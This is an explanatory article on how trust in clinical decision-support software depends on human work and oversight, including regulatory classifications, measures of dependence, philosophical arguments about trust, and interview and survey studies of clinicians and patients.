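# Dependence on human input and oversight as a component of trust in clinical decision-support technology

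## What clinical decision support is and what trusting it means

Clinical decision support (CDS) is software that helps clinicians or patients make health decisions by giving them information or advice about a particular case. It takes in facts about the patient, such as age, laboratory results and current medicines, and returns output such as a warning or a suggested diagnosis. CDS ranges from very simple to very elaborate software. *A Human(e) Factor in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2019), a viewpoint article from University Medical Center Utrecht, includes both an if-then rule that compares a blood test with its reference range and an AI system that points radiologists to incidental findings. Many of these tools display a result and leave the decision to a person, but some act by themselves, as an implanted defibrillator does. A hospital therefore has to decide how much autonomy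 a tool has (what it may do without a person's approval) separately from assessing its accuracy.

All of these tools depend on people. Programmers write them, clinicians supply the thresholds, ward staff enter the data, and somebody has to notice when the output is wrong.

### Three tools

A drug-interaction warning is an example of rule-based decision support. Pharmacists draw up a table of medicines that are dangerous together, such as the blood thinner warfarin and an antibiotic that strengthens its effect. When a doctor prescribes the antibiotic, the software checks the patient's medication list, finds warfarin and shows a warning. The same inputs always give the same output, and anyone with the table can trace why the warning appeared. In *Artificial Intelligence and Human Trust in Healthcare*, Asan, Bayrak and Choudhury (2020) count that predictability among the main reasons people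 come to trust rule-based software.

To build a model that predicts deterioration, developers instead fit it to the records of past patients. The model then uses a current patient's pulse, blood pressure and laboratory values to estimate the probability that the patient will soon become critically ill. No person chooses how much weight each measurement gets, but people still decide what the probability means on the ward. In the Utrecht article's example, clinicians decide that a risk of 0.75 calls for an amber warning light.

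The newest of the three is a language model (software trained on very large amounts of text) that reads a patient's notes and proposes a diagnosis. KIOS's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than ER doctors* (2026) describes a patient at a Boston hospital who had a blood clot in the lungs, improved, and then got worse. The medical team suspected that the medication was failing. Researchers gave the records to an OpenAI model, which correctly linked the decline to the patient's history of lupus, an autoimmune disease that can inflame the heart.

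Results like that are no longer rare. In the same study, published in *Science* in April 2026, a model from 2024 found the right or a very close diagnosis in 67% of emergency cases at check-in, compared with about 50% to 55% for physicians (Rock-Torcivia, 2026, *Study shows LLMs can diagnose ER patients more accurately than physicians*). In October 2026, Revell reported in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* that a Microsoft system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. This peer-reviewed result came from controlled simulations, according to *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (International Business Times UK, 2026).

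US law already treats such tools differently according to whether a clinician can check the output. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 took some decision-support software out of the legal definition of a medical device, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains where it draws the line in its guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). To stay outside the definition, software must meet four criteria:

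- It does not analyse medical images or signals from measuring devices.
- It works from ordinary medical information about the patient, or from sources such as clinical guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's decision and does not direct it.
- It lets the professional review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that nobody has to rely mainly on the software.

Drug-interaction alerts typically meet the requirement to support rather than direct clinicians, according to the training provider CITI Program. FDA staff members Faruq and Deoras (2026) explain in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* that a sepsis alarm fails this requirement because it gives a specific diagnosis when the clinician has little time to weigh it. The FDA is more lenient with software that suggests diagnoses from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values. Even when this software offers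 a single diagnosis because the alternatives are highly improbable, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules as long as a clinician is meant to review and finalise the output.

### Trust and reliance

In everyday speech, "trust" can mean a feeling about a tool or the act of using it. The usual distinction between the two comes from Lee and See's *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review of research on how people work with automated systems. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when that person is uncertain and could come to harm. Reliance is behaviour, which in medicine means acting on a tool's output.

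Clinicians' trust in a tool often doesn't match their reliance on it. A nurse may doubt a deterioration alarm but answer it because hospital policy requires it, and a doctor may think highly of a diagnostic tool but never open it because the clinic is running late. Lee and See give workload and lack of time as reasons why trust guides reliance without fully determining it.

Trustworthiness is different again. It consists of the features of a tool that justify trusting it, whether or not anyone does. When trust runs ahead of what the tool can do, people misuse it. Lee and See recall the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew failed to step in when the navigation system malfunctioned, and which drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. When trust falls short, people leave a useful tool alone. Low trust can sink a carefully made product, and Jones, Thornton and Wyatt (2021), in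 *Enhancing trust in clinical decision support systems*, offer the case of PRODIGY, a tool that the British health department commissioned for general practitioners. In a large trial few of them used it and it changed neither practice nor patient outcomes. One told interviewers of not wanting to stand before a court defending a decision on the strength of computer guidelines. (The timing of the advice was a problem too, so distrust does not explain the whole failure.)

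More trust is not always better. Asan and colleagues point out that a clinician who trusts a system completely accepts every recommendation, including the wrong ones. They argue for an "optimal" level of trust at which the clinician stays somewhat sceptical, but concede that nobody yet knows how to measure this level.

A hospital needs appropriate reliance from its staff, which means following the tool when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) identify two ways of failing at this, over-reliance (accepting incorrect advice) and under-reliance (rejecting correct advice). They also warn against inferring too much from a user's agreement with a tool. If a tool is right in 95 cases out of 100 and a doctor accepts all 100 suggestions, the doctor scores 95% without showing any ability to tell good suggestions from bad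 ones.

To test for that ability, researchers have to include cases in which the tool is wrong. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) included such cases in a study of 46 physicians who assess skin conditions. Each completed 16 rounds with a language model's help, which gave 736 paired decisions, and the invitation did not mention that some of the model's answers were incorrect. The physicians became more accurate with the model, but they also relied on some of its incorrect answers. Both results matter to a hospital, and an accuracy figure alone would have hidden the second. Experiments with professionals are still scarce in this field. Of the 22 studies of appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices.

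### What trust rests on

Lee and See sort the grounds for trusting an automated system into performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the system does, including its record so far. For a model that predicts patient deterioration, a ward sister might want to know how many of last month's alarms came before a real decline. Process is how the system works and whether its method suits the situation. She would ask which measurements go into the score. Purpose is why the designers built the system and whether the ward is using it as they intended. A model designed for adult surgical wards may have a good record and a sensible method and still be unsuitable for a maternity ward.

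People infer one ground for trust from another. A clinician who has watched a tool succeed for a year will tend to assume that its method is sound, and one who understands the method will form expectations about its results. Lee and See report that trust is fairly stable when it rests on several grounds and fragile when it rests on only one. This is a problem for language models because a doctor cannot read one in full, as they can an interaction rule. Trust in the model therefore depends heavily on its performance, which may not carry over from one hospital's patients to another's. Asan and colleagues write that an AI tool's reliability depends on its user and its input data. Their example is a skin-cancer system whose developers took less than 5% of the training data from dark-skinned patients.

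It also helps for trust to have what Lee and See call specificity, meaning that it applies to a single function of a system, or to the system's condition at a given moment, rather than to the whole product. A doctor might reasonably accept a tool's drug interaction warnings and ignore its dosing suggestions.

### Trusting the people behind the tool

Some philosophers doubt that anyone can trust software. Jones and colleagues quote Annette Baier, who holds that a trusted party must be capable of good or ill will. On her view, people who say they trust a chair are either speaking metaphorically or mean that they trust whoever made it. Lee and See, by contrast, let a machine count as the trusted agent. The disagreement is partly about words, but if trusting a tool really means trusting its makers, as Baier's view suggests, then a hospital needs evidence about what those people did and will go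 on doing, as well as a figure for the tool's accuracy.

Jones and colleagues take their questions about developers from the philosopher Onora O'Neill. In *Accuracy, Independence, and Trust* (2004), an essay on a dispute between the British government and the BBC, O'Neill argues that people sensibly place or refuse trust in specific claims and commitments, based on the evidence they can gather. They do not need proof, and she says trust is hardly needed where proof or a guarantee is available. Applied to CDS, her approach gives a hospital three things to ask about a developer.

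1. Are the developer's claims true? A statement about accuracy either fits the facts or does not, and an evaluation can test it.
2. Will the developer keep its commitments, such as a promise to update the software when guidelines change?
3. Is the developer competent to do what it has promised? Jones and colleagues look for signs such as a skilled team, a formal analysis of hazards, good training data and compliance with medical-device law.

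The first question is about present facts, and a good study can answer it. The other two are about future conduct, so the hospital has to judge them by track record and by what it knows about the firm. Even for the first question, it matters who runs the study. Jones and colleagues cite a systematic review in which developers who evaluated their own systems were three times as likely to get positive results as independent evaluators. They conclude that independent people should do the testing and publish the protocol along with the results.

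Jones and colleagues wrote their framework for developers and deliberately left out the tool's deployment. But a hospital's own staff often choose the local alarm threshold, connect the laboratory feed and decide who answers alerts overnight. O'Neill's questions apply equally to those staff. For example, a clinician might ask whether a pharmacist really reviews every override, and whether the hospital will still be paying for that pharmacist next year. Clinicians have a stake in the answers because, as Jones and colleagues note, they remain legally responsible for their advice and treatment whether or not they used a CDS tool.

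### Three kinds of human contribution

The human work around a tool consists of programming and other preparation, supervision during use, and peer validation, in which clinicians or researchers who did not build the tool assess it. An ordinary kidney-dose alert involves all three. The kidneys clear metformin, a common diabetes drug, so it can build up in a patient whose kidneys are failing. The Utrecht article's rule is to block the prescription if kidney function is impaired.

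Turning that line into software takes a good deal of work. A clinician has to define "impaired", perhaps as an estimated filtration rate below 30 millilitres a minute. A programmer has to connect the rule to the right laboratory field in the right units. Someone has to decide what happens when the latest kidney test is eight months old or there is none, and someone has to remember to include combination tablets that contain metformin under another name.

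Supervision begins when the alert goes live. A prescriber who knows that the patient's kidneys have recovered since the last test may override the alert. A pharmacist who reads the monthly log may notice that doctors override nine alerts in ten and ask why. But if the alert never fires because the programmer picked the wrong laboratory field, the prescriber has nothing to judge, and the screen looks the same as it would for a patient with healthy kidneys. When a clinician fails to act because no prompt came, Faruq and Deoras call the mistake an error of omission. They class it under automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system.

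Peer validation can find that silent failure. Pharmacists from another hospital might run the alert on a thousand old prescriptions for patients whose kidney function they know, then count the dangerous orders it let through and the safe ones it blocked. Endorsement by a respected colleague is a weaker form of peer validation, because the colleague never saw the missing alerts either. Clinicians still give it weight, and some of those interviewed in *Ethically aligning a cardiovascular AI-DSS to exclude coronary artery disease* named colleagues' trust as well as external validation as a reason to trust a tool.

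None of these tasks fully replaces the others. Outside testers who checked the alert in March could not have known that the laboratory would change its units in June, and a careful prescriber cannot make up for a threshold that was wrong from the start. For each tool, a hospital therefore has to decide who must do what, and how well, before anyone may act on an output.

The answer will differ between the three tools. With the interaction rule, most of the effort goes into the table, and a prescriber can check a warning in seconds. A deterioration alarm leaves little time for checking at the bedside, so more depends on the earlier testing. The language model is the hardest case because it may diagnose more accurately than the doctor who checks it. A hospital that relies on that doctor's review needs to know whether the doctor will correct more errors than they introduce.

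## How dependence on people differs from reliability and from autonomy

A decision-support tool can need a great deal of human work even if it is nearly always right or can act without a person's approval. A hospital therefore has to assess reliability, dependence and autonomy separately. Reliability is the probability that a tool gives a correct output under stated conditions of use, including who enters the data, who updates the rules and whether anyone checks the result. Dependence is how far that probability falls when one of these human contributions is missing or poor. Autonomy is what the tool may do without a person's approval, and somebody has to grant that permission.

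### Putting a number on dependence

Take an invented tool that judges whether a patient has sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It is right in 95% of cases when trained staff enter the observations and in 80% when untrained staff do. Its dependence on trained data entry is the difference:

P(correct | trained entry) − P(correct | untrained entry) = 0.95 − 0.80 = 0.15

If a tool's reliability falls from 95% to 80% when untrained staff enter the cases, errors rise from 50 to 200 per 1,000 patients. A hospital where untrained staff enter 40% of the cases would get a reliability of 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.80, or 89%, rather than the advertised 95%.

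A tool has a separate dependence figure for each human contribution, and these figures don't simply add up. Suppose two pharmacists check the same list of doses. If one is away, the other catches almost everything and reliability falls by one point. If both are away, it might fall by 20. A hospital that tested only one absence at a time would wrongly conclude that the checking added almost nothing to reliability.

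A test of how much a tool depends on people should compare good human work with the kind of poor work that really happens, such as a drug-interaction table that nobody has updated for two years. Comparing good programming with none is uninformative, because without programmers there would be no tool. The test should use the same cases under both conditions. If a hospital compares daytime entries by trained clerks with night-time entries by whoever is free, it can't separate the effect of the data entry from the effect of having sicker patients at night.

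Low dependence does not by itself make a tool good. A tool that is right 60% of the time no matter who operates it has zero dependence but is too inaccurate to use on a ward. Dependence can also be negative. If a tool alone is right in 95% of cases and a doctor's review lowers the accuracy of the final decisions to 93%, dependence on that review is minus 2 points, and patients would be better off without the review.

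A hospital sets a tool's autonomy and can change it in an afternoon, without the calculation that reliability requires. For example, one setting may determine whether retinal-screening software issues a referral immediately or holds it until a doctor signs. The software reads the photographs equally well either way. A manager can also give a poor tool a great deal of autonomy.

### Four tools on three scales

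The placings below are rough judgements, not measurements.

| Tool | Reliability | Dependence on people | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implantable defibrillator | High if a specialist has set it well for the patient | Heavy beforehand, none at the moment of the shock | High: it gives treatment |
| Drug-interaction alert | High for listed drug pairs and recorded medicines only | Heavy, both beforehand and during use | Low: it shows a warning |
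| Autonomous retinal screener | High on clear photographs | Heavy beforehand and when staff take the photograph | High for the diagnosis, none for treatment |
| Chatbot used by patients | Varies with what the patient types | Heavy, mostly on the patient | High for advice, none for treatment |

The implantable defibrillator has the most autonomy of the four tools, yet it depends heavily on a decision made in a clinic months earlier. The device monitors the heartbeat and delivers a shock when it detects a dangerous rhythm. It can't wait for approval, because the patient may lose consciousness within seconds. But *A Human(e) Factor in Clinical Decision Support Systems* lists the tuning of these devices among the jobs that need a clinician's expertise. A cardiologist sets the heart rate at which treatment starts. If the setting is too low, the patient may get a painful shock for a harmless fast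 heartbeat, and if it is too high, the device may leave a deadly one untreated.

Autonomous retinal screening, which looks for eye damage from diabetes, still depends on people. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Diabetic Retinopathy*, by Channa, Wolf and Abramoff, uses it as an example of autonomous AI, defined as algorithms that can make clinical decisions without human oversight. One such product, IDx-DR, received its own US billing code in 2020, according to the National Academy of Medicine's *Meeting the Moment*. No eye specialist has to read the photograph, but clinic staff have to take it, and those who did so in the product's main trial were trained first. Experts also had to grade images so that developers could build and test the software. After the screening, somebody has to get the patient to an eye clinic.

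The drug-interaction alert has the least autonomy, and it needs constant work from people. If nobody has recorded the warfarin that another clinic prescribed, no warning appears. Tools can fail because people won't do this work. The National Academy of Medicine describes the diagnostic programs of the 1970s and 1980s, such as MYCIN, which used rules written by experts. These programs were separate from the hospital's main computer systems, so clinicians had to retype many facts about each patient, and updating the rules often meant more manual entry. Doctors never embraced them, and they fell out of use.

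A patient using a chatbot does most of the work and has to decide which symptoms to mention. Researchers found that members of the public did much worse using chatbots than the same models did alone when given the full written case. No clinician approves the answer before the patient reads it, so only the patient can check it, and they asked because they didn't know the answer.

### What the scales of autonomy leave out

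Several published scales grade automated systems by autonomy, which buyers may mistake for a measure of dependence on people. One influential scale, from *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), divides a task into acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each of these functions to a different degree. The scale grades choosing and acting on ten levels. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, at level 6 the person has a limited time to veto it, and at level 10 the computer does everything and ignores the person.

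On this model, a retinal screener has a mixed profile. Clinic staff acquire the image, the software analyses it and chooses the result, and staff arrange the referral. This profile is more useful for assessing dependence than a single number, because a low score for acquiring information indicates that a person supplies the data. It does not show how much a blurred photograph reduces accuracy. It also leaves out the people who graded the training images and those who maintain the software, because all four functions take place while the tool is in use. Parasuraman and colleagues do warn that automation changes human activity rather than merely replacing it, which is a good reason to look for work that has moved elsewhere.

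In 2020, Bitterman and colleagues proposed levels of autonomy for medical AI, adapted from those engineers use for self-driving cars. *Defining autonomy in medical AI*, a short summary of the proposal, describes it as a risk-based model to inform regulation and clinical evaluation. The five levels are data presentation, decision support, and conditional, high and full automation. A tool's level depends on who monitors for problems and responds to them, whether a clinician is available as backup, and how narrow a range of patients and settings the tool is meant for. Under conditional automation, the AI makes the decision and a clinician is the backup.

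Verdicchio and Perin (2022), in *When Doctors and AI Interact*, object that this scheme reduces everyone involved to a clinician and an AI developer. Their example is a program that looks for malformations of the corpus callosum, the band of nerve fibres joining the two halves of the brain. A scanner makes the image, standard software cleans it, and the image is scaled to match an average brain from a reference atlas. The program then compares its measurements with those of earlier patients whom doctors had classed as healthy or not. A malformation can be missed because the scanner malfunctioned, because the scaling hid it, or because the researchers who chose the measurements left out the one it alters. The program may also detect the malformation and be overruled by the clinician. For deep learning, in which the software adjusts itself by trial and error on labelled examples, Verdicchio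 and Perin add to the people involved those who choose the network's structure and those who supply the training data.

They take this as a reason to think that autonomy in medical AI is very difficult to define, since the algorithms depend so strongly on people. That goes too far if autonomy is a permission. A hospital can say exactly which decisions the program may take alone, however many people stand behind it. But their list of people does show why a level number is a poor guide to dependence. (Bitterman and colleagues don't ignore this work. They want closely supervised pilots for any AI system and continued monitoring afterwards. The level just doesn't include it.)

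US doctors bill for their services with codes that the American Medical Association (AMA) maintains. The AMA's *CPT Appendix S*, which a panel revised in May 2026, sorts AI software into three categories by its output. Assistive software supplies clinically relevant data without a score or a conclusion, and a clinician has to interpret it. Augmentative software produces a new measure, such as a risk score, but no independent conclusion. Autonomous software reaches an interpretation without a clinician's involvement at the time, and it has three levels:

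- **Level I:** the software recommends a diagnosis or a treatment, and a clinician accepts or rejects it.
- **Level II:** the software will go ahead with its recommendation, but clinicians get a reasonable opportunity to stop it first.
- **Level III:** the software starts treatment by itself and continues unless a clinician intervenes. A clinician still reviews how it performs, typically over many interventions.

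"Autonomous" software at Level I cannot act on a patient until somebody agrees, and the AMA expects oversight even at Level III. The word "automatically" in these definitions refers only to the step from input to output. The algorithm's work may or may not include acquiring and preparing the data. A screening program that needs a trained photographer could therefore be in the same category as a program that reads a routine blood test.

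Buyers will see these labels more often. The AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech* reports that the code set had one AI code in 2021 and that the panel has since accepted 43. It also suggests that precise terms help physicians understand how much oversight an algorithm needs, but the terms clarify only whether a clinician must approve the output. *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, a review of robots in clinical care, recommends reporting four things separately: what the robot can do, what the AI can recommend, how far the work proceeds without continuous input, and who sets goals, approves risky actions and remains accountable. A hospital that did this would describe the tool much better, but it would still need to test what happens when people do their part badly.

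### Why a reliable tool still needs people

Some writers on medical AI come close to saying that if a tool is right often enough, it doesn't matter whose work lies behind it. Hatherley's *Limits of Trust in Medical AI* quotes Bjerring and Busch, who hold that a practitioner who knows of a more accurate and reliable source should treat it as an expert and align her verdicts with it.

A hospital could have good grounds for dropping review when the tool is much better than the doctor who checks it. That doesn't mean the tool needs no people, because the testers measured its reliability with particular people doing particular things. In the sepsis example, the software reaches 95% with the trained clerks and 80% without them, so a manager who lays off the clerks can't expect the 95% figure to hold.

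One of the more careful defences of relying on opaque software also shows this dependence on people. In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) argue that a doctor can have good reason to believe an algorithm's result even if nobody can follow its internal workings. They don't think that explanatory software solves the problem. A second program may draw a heatmap of the parts of a mole that led to a diagnosis of skin cancer, but the doctor then has to trust that the heatmap represents what the first program did. Durán and Jongsma think belief can be justified by outside evidence that the algorithm is reliable, which comes from verification and validation, robustness tests, the record of successes and failures, and expert knowledge. People have to produce all of this evidence, and some of it goes out of date.

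Durán and Jongsma add that a justified belief is not enough to justify an action. A program may correctly find that a treatment would shrink an elderly patient's tumour, but whether to give it depends on how the patient weighs extra months against the burden of treatment. The Utrecht article names this judgement as one that needs a health professional, and greater accuracy would not remove that need. A hospital should not count a person kept in the decision for this reason as a safety check, because their role is not to catch the tool's mistakes.

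### Whether anyone can trust a medical AI

Philosophers disagree about whether "trust" is the right word for people's reliance on medical AI. Hatherley argues that people can rely on it but cannot trust it. He imagines a thief who plans a burglary around a homeowner's habit of leaving at nine every Monday. The thief relies on the homeowner, but he doesn't trust her in the way that a man with a painful chronic illness trusts the GP who has looked after him for 15 years.

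Hatherley argues that the patient's case involves motive and obligation, which are missing from the thief's. On Russell Hardin's account, for example, trusting someone means believing that she considers your interests because they are yours, and software has no motives. A doctor who accepts a patient's trust also has an obligation to do what he trusts her to do, and the patient can blame her if she doesn't try. It makes no sense to blame an AI system, even if its wrong diagnosis leads to an avoidable death. Hatherley would therefore replace the phrase "trustworthy AI" with "reliable AI". He also fears that as doctors come to defer to software, patients will be relying on something that cannot care about them.

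Ferrario, Loi and Viganò (2020), in *Trust does not need to be human*, reply that Hatherley gets this result by assuming that trust must look like trust between people. On their account, which also fits machines, trusting a medical AI means relying on it with little monitoring or control of the features that make it trustworthy. The thief is a problem for this simple test, since he might stop watching the house and still not trust the homeowner in any ordinary sense. But the test does capture a difference clinicians would recognise between using a result and using it without checking it.

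Mainz, in *Medical AI*, a later reply to Hatherley, asks whether trust is really the issue. For a hospital choosing a tool, the word "trust" matters less than the debate suggests. Both sides accept that software can be reliable. Hatherley's argument, like Baier's, also leads back to the people behind the tool. When he asks who should take the blame for a fatal misdiagnosis, he names the designers, the supervising clinician and the hospital. However, his argument covers only trust between individuals, not trust in institutions such as a hospital.

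### Whether supervision is a sign of distrust

Ferrario, Loi and Viganò describe trusting a tool as relying on it with little monitoring. By that account, a hospital that monitors a tool closely does not fully trust it, which is awkward for anyone who wants both trust and supervision. Ordinary experience supports this up to a point. A doctor who reworks every dose calculation by hand doesn't trust the calculator and gains little from having it. Verifying 40 alerts in a shift, at three minutes each, would take her two hours.

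The person who monitors a system need not be the person who relies on it. A pharmacist can audit a sample of the alerts each month so that the doctor on the ward doesn't have to verify each one. The doctor then trusts the alerts in Ferrario and colleagues' sense, and has a good reason to. Without the audit, she would monitor them just as little, but her trust would rest on habit. Kerasidou and colleagues make a similar argument about the public in *Before and beyond trust* (2021). They put reliance first, backed by enforceable regulation, and treat trust as something that may emerge later because the people in charge have deserved it. Supervision of this kind helps to justify the trust that follows.

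The doctor still needs to know when to stop relying on the tool. Verdicchio and Perin borrow a legal rule they call the principle of confidence. People who share a risky activity, such as drivers on a road or a team in an operating theatre, may assume that the others are taking due care and have no duty to check constantly. That changes when there are concrete signs that someone is failing. Under this rule, a doctor may normally rely on a diagnostic tool but must contradict it when she has serious doubts about its reliability. She also cannot claim the rule's protection if she uses the tool for a purpose regulators have not authorised.

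Verdicchio and Perin see two weaknesses in their own proposal. It assumes that AI systems are normally reliable, which they thought was premature to say of some systems in 2022. Also, a doctor who doesn't examine the tool's conclusions may never see the signs that should make her doubt them. The second weakness is harder to overcome because, as the software improves and errors become rarer, she gets less practice in spotting them. Her duty to contradict the tool only helps if she notices its errors, so someone else has to look for them as well.

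In *Human-controllable AI*, Liu and Xu (2025) trace the history of automation from steam engines onwards and conclude that human control has become more crucial as machines have gained autonomy. They argue from history and ethics, without experimental evidence, and one of their recommendations fits medicine badly. They would let AI decide alone in low-risk routine tasks and restrict it to a supporting role in high-risk ones. An implantable defibrillator is a high-risk device, but requiring approval for each shock would kill patients. Human control has to come instead from the cardiologist who sets the device and the clinic that later checks its record of shocks.

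## Finding out what clinicians and patients expect people to do

Clinicians and patients often have firm views about which people should be responsible for a tool, and they may ignore it if those people aren't involved. Interviews are the best way for a hospital to learn the reasons for these views, and questionnaires show how common a view is among those who reply. Experiments that vary the human role in an invented case can establish that the role changes people's answers. The only way to find out whether people rely on a tool at the right times is to watch what they do with its advice.

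### Eighty interviews about trust

In *Stakeholder Criteria for Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Based Computer Perception Tools*, Rai, Hurley and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 adolescents, 20 caregivers, 20 clinicians and 20 developers about software that infers a person's mental state from phone and wearable-device data such as movement, location and voice. They drew five criteria for trust from the transcripts. Outputs should agree with what people already know, come from well-trained and validated models, be explainable, allow for the complexity of illness, and support clinicians' judgement without replacing it. The table breaks these down and gives the number of people who raised each point.

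| What people wanted | Adolescents | Caregivers | Clinicians | Developers | All 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with their own beliefs and experience | 7 | 1 | 6 | 3 | 17 |
| Agreement with other trusted sources | 5 | 8 | 8 | 1 | 22 |
| Evidence of extensive, representative training | 0 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 13 |
| Evidence of accuracy and validation | 3 | 3 | 7 | 6 | 19 |
| A view of the variables behind an output | 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
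| Clear criteria for classifying people | 1 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 11 |
| Allowance for the complexity of illness | 0 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 10 |
| Allowance for differences in symptoms | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Support for clinicians' judgement, not its replacement | 0 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 12 |

The interviewers asked open questions, and the table counts who happened to bring a subject up. Only 12 people raised the last point, but the other 68 may object to software replacing their doctor too. The counts are also rough. No adolescent appears in the last row, yet the article quotes two patients under that heading, one of whom wanted monitoring to be "just one component of the overall assessment". A hospital can use interviews like these to list the human roles people care about, but it shouldn't use them to rank those roles.

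The most common request was for agreement with other trusted sources, which were usually people. One caregiver would take the computer's finding to a doctor and believe it once a second or third opinion confirmed it.

Rai and colleagues treat this result as a warning. Checking an output against one's own impression is sensible when a tool is new and unproven, but it invites confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. A doctor who accepts a tool's diagnosis only when it matches her own will be no more accurate than she was without it. She would reject the tool's diagnosis in the cases she gets wrong, where it could help her most.

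The researchers also worry that people assume a colleague or institution they respect has already appraised the tool, a habit they call surrogate trust. One clinician said that patients ask questions about a product from Google or Amazon but none about one developed by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Relying on an endorsement is reasonable for people without the time or training to assess software themselves, but it fails if the colleague also relied on someone else's endorsement. Rai and colleagues want hospital boards to vet tools before anyone uses them, so that endorsements are based on an actual appraisal. When a nurse says she trusts a tool because the consultant does, the interviewer should ask what the consultant checked.

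### Clinicians who had the tool on their ward

Most of those patients and clinicians were imagining a future product. Two other teams interviewed staff about software already running in their hospitals.

Schwartz, George and colleagues (2022), in *Factors Influencing Clinician Trust in Predictive Clinical Decision Support Systems*, spoke to 17 nurses, physicians and other prescribers about CONCERN, a system that predicts deterioration partly from nurses' documentation, such as how often they record vital signs and what they write in their notes. It marks each patient green, yellow or red. Here too, agreement with a clinician's own impression built trust and disagreement reduced it, although people who regarded the colour as one more piece of information were less bothered when it seemed wrong. Some wanted to know that clinicians had helped to develop the system, or that they themselves could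 report problems with it. They also asked for published studies, and one physician said that colleagues' stories of patients whose deterioration was caught early would be very persuasive.

Some of the nurses had changed how they documented, or said they would, to make the score match their own view of the patient. This is a serious problem for anyone who judges the score by whether it agrees with the nurse. CONCERN's developers built it on notes that nurses wrote for other reasons. If nurses start writing to influence the score, a red circle may only reflect the nurse's own opinion, and she will trust the system more because it agrees with her.

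Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022), in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, interviewed 20 physicians and nurses who used TREWS, an early-warning system for sepsis, at a 285-bed community hospital. None of them fully understood the machine learning behind it, and some wrongly thought it checked measurements against fixed thresholds, but they didn't see this as an obstacle. They came to trust the system by watching how it behaved with different patients, hearing a colleague or department head recommend it, and reading about its validation. They also valued being able to question the development team and adjust the alerts.

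Usage records give some support to what they said. Over two years at five hospitals, TREWS produced 31,591 alerts, and staff entered an evaluation for 89% of them. Henry and colleagues report that for most other systems, staff respond to between 6% and 45% of alerts unless the hospital has people dedicated to the task. Only 38% of the evaluated TREWS alerts were confirmed as sepsis, so staff kept responding even though most alerts were false. The response rate is good evidence that they paid attention, but it doesn't show whether they judged each alert correctly.

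The two groups differed over how much they needed to understand. CONCERN's users wanted to know why a patient had been marked yellow, while TREWS's users thought that knowing the logic of an individual alert wouldn't change their decisions. One likely reason is that TREWS alerted only after a sign of organ dysfunction, which a physician could check at the bedside, whereas CONCERN could flag a patient who seemed well. People may care less about how a tool works when they can check its output against the patient.

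Both sets of interviews probably make the tools look a little better than they were. The CONCERN participants knew their interviewer was on the project team, and Schwartz and colleagues acknowledge that some may have held back criticism. The TREWS hospital had an unusually close relationship with the developers.

### What questionnaires add

Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, surveyed 57 emergency and intensive-care clinicians at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta and interviewed 11. In the survey, 79% agreed that understanding how AI arrives at its outputs increases their trust, while 47% agreed that AI provides reliable insights. The researchers interpret this gap as a sign that trust depends on transparency. That may be true, but the first statement is very easy to agree with. Every respondent also rated transparency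 as important or very important, so those ratings don't help a manager choose between better explanations and another pharmacist. Of the 57 respondents, 35 had never used AI in practice, whereas the sepsis team at Henry's hospital had used it and managed without the explanation.

People's answers depend on the case they are asked about. In the same survey, 75% would trust AI for a stable ward patient and 44% for a critically ill one, which suggests that people want more human control as the danger rises. But the five clinicians whom Darla and colleagues took through a case of septic shock were more sceptical about using AI for the routine first steps, such as initial fluids, than for harder choices later on. Five clinicians are too few to outweigh a survey of 57, but a hospital would still do better to ask about particular decisions than about "serious cases" in general.

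Researchers should also ask about trust and oversight separately. In *Understanding Physician Attitudes Toward AI in Clinical Decision-Making*, a survey of 201 physicians in Saudi Arabia, 165 said they trusted AI recommendations and 128 believed AI would always need human oversight. At least 92 physicians must have held both opinions, so a request for supervision is a poor sign of distrust.

An earlier survey of 605 health professionals in Jordan found them generally optimistic about AI. Abu Assab, Al Bahar and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, then interviewed 22 professionals to learn what such a survey leaves out, including when they would trust a recommendation and when they would question or override it. Their trust depended on evidence that the tool worked on local patients, the backing of their institution,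 and a clear answer about who would be responsible for a mistake. They accepted AI as an aid to their own judgement, particularly for screening and flagging risks. Hospitals that run their own interviews should note, as Abu Assab and colleagues did, whether each person is speaking from direct use of AI, from experience with older software or from expectation alone.

Patlients' answers pose a different problem because the questions often leave the human role vague. Tessari, Esenia and colleagues (2026), in *Patient trust and readiness for digital health-enabled precision care after heart transplantation*, surveyed 93 heart-transplant recipients in Padua. Of these, 74.2% agreed that an app or device would be more useful and reliable if it included guidance from the clinicians treating them, and 53.3% preferred a physician's advice to an app's. Neither figure shows what the clinicians should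 do. They might write the app's advice once, review each patient's data every week, or answer the phone when something looks wrong, which would take very different amounts of work. It is more useful to know that 68.8% would rather contact their physician when worried than rely on the app's notifications. These patients want to be able to reach someone, and the hospital can assign staff to that.

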